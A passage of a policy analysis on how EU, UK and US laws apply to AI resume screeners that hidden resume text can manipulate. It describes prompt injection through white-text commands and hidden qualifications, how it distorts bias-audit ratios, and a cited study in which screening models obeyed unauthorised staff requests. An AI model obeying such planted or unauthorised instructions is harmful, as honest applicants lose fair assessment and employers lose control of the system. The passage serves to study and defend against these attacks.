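The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The main stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

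Some duties did begin in August, including rules on informing users and marking AI-generated content (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An AI interviewer may have to disclose that it is a machine, but these rules do little for applicants whose resumes AI screens in the background.

Many screeners will remain outside the high-risk rules even in December 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It isn't clear whether replacing the language model inside a screener would count as a significant change. If it does, a vendor could avoid the security rule by keeping an old model, which may well be easier to fool than a new one.

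### What employers will owe applicants in the EU

Once the rules apply, Article 26 will require employers to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants about its use and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. To the extent they control the input data, employers must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer doesn't write the resumes, but it may be able to choose whether the screener receives all the extracted text or only the visible words. A regulator could reasonably argue that the employer controls the input to that extent.

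Vendors will have to look for biases in the data they use to train or test their systems and take steps to correct them. The Omnibus also allows vendors and employers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This could give an employer a lawful way to check whether its hidden-text detector wrongly flags disabled applicants more often than others.

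Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* says the employer must provide the explanation, even when a person was involved in the decision. The guide, written for the original timetable, gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 86 by name. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. An employer could therefore argue that no screener is legally high-risk before then. That seems the better reading, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

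An explanation would help Fay more than Eli, because she could learn that a detector had flagged her. Eli could learn why the screener gave him his score, but not that the applicant ranked one place above him had hidden a command.

### Uber's drivers and automatic rejection

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives applicants some of these rights. A company may not let an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life, as DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) summarises the rule. The rule, in Article 22, has exceptions, including explicit consent and contractual necessity, but in either case the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the rule is meant to cover.

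The Uber case resembles an employer automatically rejecting every applicant a detector flags. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involvement. Drivers couldn't earn money through the app while suspended. A detector's flag is also a suspicion of dishonesty, but a rejected applicant loses only a chance of a job, while a suspended driver loses existing work. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber plans to appeal.

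In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice weakened employers' usual defence that a recruiter makes the final decision. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a result.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Under the proposal, a company could use automation alone even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal is separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act.

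The GDPR has no rule about manipulated input. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and their processing systems secure, and a regulator might apply those duties to a screener that can be manipulated with a line of white text. But the accuracy duty would be an odd way to protect Eli, since the false score is in Dana's record.

### What CNIL has said about hidden prompts

CNIL, the French data protection regulator, doesn't appear to have published a position on hidden prompts. *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the technology site Clubic, has a summary line saying that CNIL is "keeping an eye" on the practice. That is a journalist's phrase, and it doesn't show that the regulator has issued guidance or opened an investigation.

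DPO Consulting's *CNIL 2026 Priorities* (2026) reports that recruitment is one of CNIL's three inspection priorities this year, and that the three together account for around a fifth of its inspections. CNIL will also supervise parts of the AI Act in France. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) reports that CNIL has complained of limited resources compared with its growing workload. An inspector checking how an employer handles applicants' data could ask about hidden text but is not required to.

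### Looser rules on automation in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let employers make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, provided they tell applicants about such decisions, let them respond, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the Act, a decision counts as fully automated if no human had any meaningful involvement in it, so it still counts if a recruiter clicks "approve" on every recommendation.

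Many of the employers in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* were probably making fully automated decisions without realising it. The change helps these employers because they no longer need to fit one of the old exceptions, but they must recognise that a decision is automated before they can offer the safeguards.

In November 2024, the ICO reported on its audits of several vendors of AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, including regular checks for accuracy and bias, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. These recommendations don't create a general legal duty to run a bias audit. Public employers have a stronger duty. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police facial recognition, the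 Court of Appeal held that the force had broken equality law by not doing enough to find out whether its software was biased.

Britain relies on general security duties and advice to address manipulation. The government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, which ETSI used as a basis for its own work, is voluntary.

### New York City's audits and how few employers publish them

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known American law on hiring software, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The penalty is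 up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

Few employers seem to comply, or to think they have to. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, didn't use such software, or decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters had enough discretion.

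The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't see what software an employer uses.

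The city's rules specify which selection rates an auditor must calculate. They don't ask whether the tool can resist manipulation.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's Civil Rights Council issued employment regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. In a discrimination case, the court may consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations don't require a bias test, but they do require employers to keep their automated-decision data for four years, which would help a plaintiff find out why a screener rejected someone.

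The state's privacy agency has separate regulations for technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. From January 1, 2027, businesses above certain size or data thresholds must give notice before using it and explain its decisions on request. They must also offer an opt-out, unless they provide an appeal to a human or qualify for another exception. The exception for hiring applies if the tool only assesses the applicant's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant could argue that a screener that follows hidden instructions doesn't work for that purpose. Nobody appears to have tried this argument, and one successful injection wouldn't prove that the screener doesn't work.

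Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using postal codes as a stand-in for those groups. Employers must tell applicants that they use AI in hiring, but the law doesn't require testing, an explanation or human review.

Colorado passed the most ambitious state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new statute, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that it also drops the impact assessment requirement. Those assessments were to record a system's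 known limitations, so an employer that knew its screener was easy to fool might have had to document that.

Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. They apply when a tool materially influences an important decision.

In all these places, a notice telling every applicant that a machine will read the resume might encourage hidden text, as Zhang and colleagues suspect publicity does. That isn't a good reason to keep honest applicants uninformed, but an employer that gives notice should expect some people to respond by adding hidden text.

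### Can the federal government override state laws?

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

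An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws and courts can strike them down, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws. Elon Musk's company x.AI is challenging Colorado's new law in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the case could delay the law's start. Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law, so federal pressure has already had some effect without a court ruling.

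California's employment regulations and Illinois HB 3773 may be harder to challenge than Colorado's original law because they apply long-standing civil rights statutes to new software. They also matter more to applicants now that the federal government has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

### How manipulated resumes can distort a bias audit

A New York City audit normally uses data from real applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by comparing groups' selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the median if it gives scores. The law sets no minimum ratio, although many readers will look for 0.8.

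Suppose that the tool selects a share *a* of the honest applicants in one group and a smaller share *b* in the other. A share *p* of each group also uses hidden text that always works. The auditor then sees

observed ratio = (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*) ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Because the same amount of manipulation raises both rates, it pushes the ratio towards 1 and makes a biased tool look fairer. The size of the effect depends on how selective the tool is. If 56% of one group and 44% of the other score above the median, the true ratio is 0.79, and 1% of manipulated resumes leaves it at 0.79. But if the tool selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, then

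true ratio = 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75

observed ratio = (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.015) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

A tool that falls short of the four-fifths threshold now appears to meet it, even though both groups used hidden text equally. If only the first group had used it, the ratio would have dropped to about 0.50.

These are extreme cases, because most hidden text contains no command and commands often fail. If only one applicant in a thousand succeeded, the observed ratio would be 0.76. So contamination is probably a small problem for most employers, and it matters most for very selective tools and for audits with results near a threshold.

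If the employer has kept the original files, an auditor can measure the effect of hidden text by removing it, scoring the resumes again and comparing the two ratios. The city also allows invented test resumes when there isn't enough real data. These avoid contamination, but they only measure how the tool scores resumes without hidden text.

An audit that covers only the screener also leaves out anyone a detector wrongly removed before scoring. The detector could flag one group five times as often as another without changing the audit's published ratio.

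No published standard for bias audits appears to cover manipulation by applicants. The US standards agency NIST discusses prompt injection in its 2024 profile for generative AI and suggests security testing, but the profile is voluntary and treats injection separately from bias in hiring. Roy and colleagues propose a broader audit that tests whether a screener responds to qualifications and ignores names, and whether it obeys people who have no authority over it, including an employer's own staff. With clear permission rules, the models' compliance with unauthorised staff requests fell from about 65% to 1%. They argue that doing well on one part of the audit doesn't show that a screener will do well on the other, and that audits should cover the whole configured system, including its prompts and permissions. Auditing the whole system makes sense because the same model can be safe in one product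 and easy to fool in another.

### Should the law require a test for injection?

The best argument for a specific duty is that the people harmed by manipulation can't do anything about it. An honest applicant can't inspect the screener and usually has no legal claim, while an employer may never learn that a good-looking candidate used hidden text. Vendors therefore have little commercial reason to look for the problem. Published results on one model also don't transfer reliably to another, so someone has to test the product employers use.

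A vendor could run a basic test by taking 300 resumes and scoring four versions of each: the original, one with a harmless addition, one with a hidden instruction and one with hidden qualifications. The 1,200 readings would be little work for software that handles many thousands of applications. If none of the 300 hidden instructions raised a score, the vendor could be about 95% confident that such instructions worked less than 1% of the time on similar resumes. The harmless addition would show how much of any change came from instability in the scoring.

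Opponents can point to the EU's general security duty, which already covers much of the same ground and can be applied to new attacks. A fixed test would go out of date, and vendors could train their products to pass it. New York City's experience also suggests that an audit requirement achieves little if employers can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. Colorado and the EU are removing or postponing duties because of their burden, so lawmakers may be reluctant to add one for a practice found in about 1% of resumes.

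A testing requirement could also make screeners worse, because a vendor that has to report only its attack success rate can lower that rate by making the model stricter with everyone. The strongest defences in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* had this side effect. Any required test should therefore also make vendors report the effect on unaltered resumes and a detector's false alarms by group.

A simpler rule would require screeners to score only text a person can see on the page, which would address both hidden commands and hidden skill lists. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the visible page with the text the model received. Lawmakers would need to allow for accessibility features and errors in reading the page, and visible instructions would still need separate testing. But vendors could meet this rule more easily than they could guarantee that no injection will ever succeed,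 and no one would have to decide which applicants meant to cheat.
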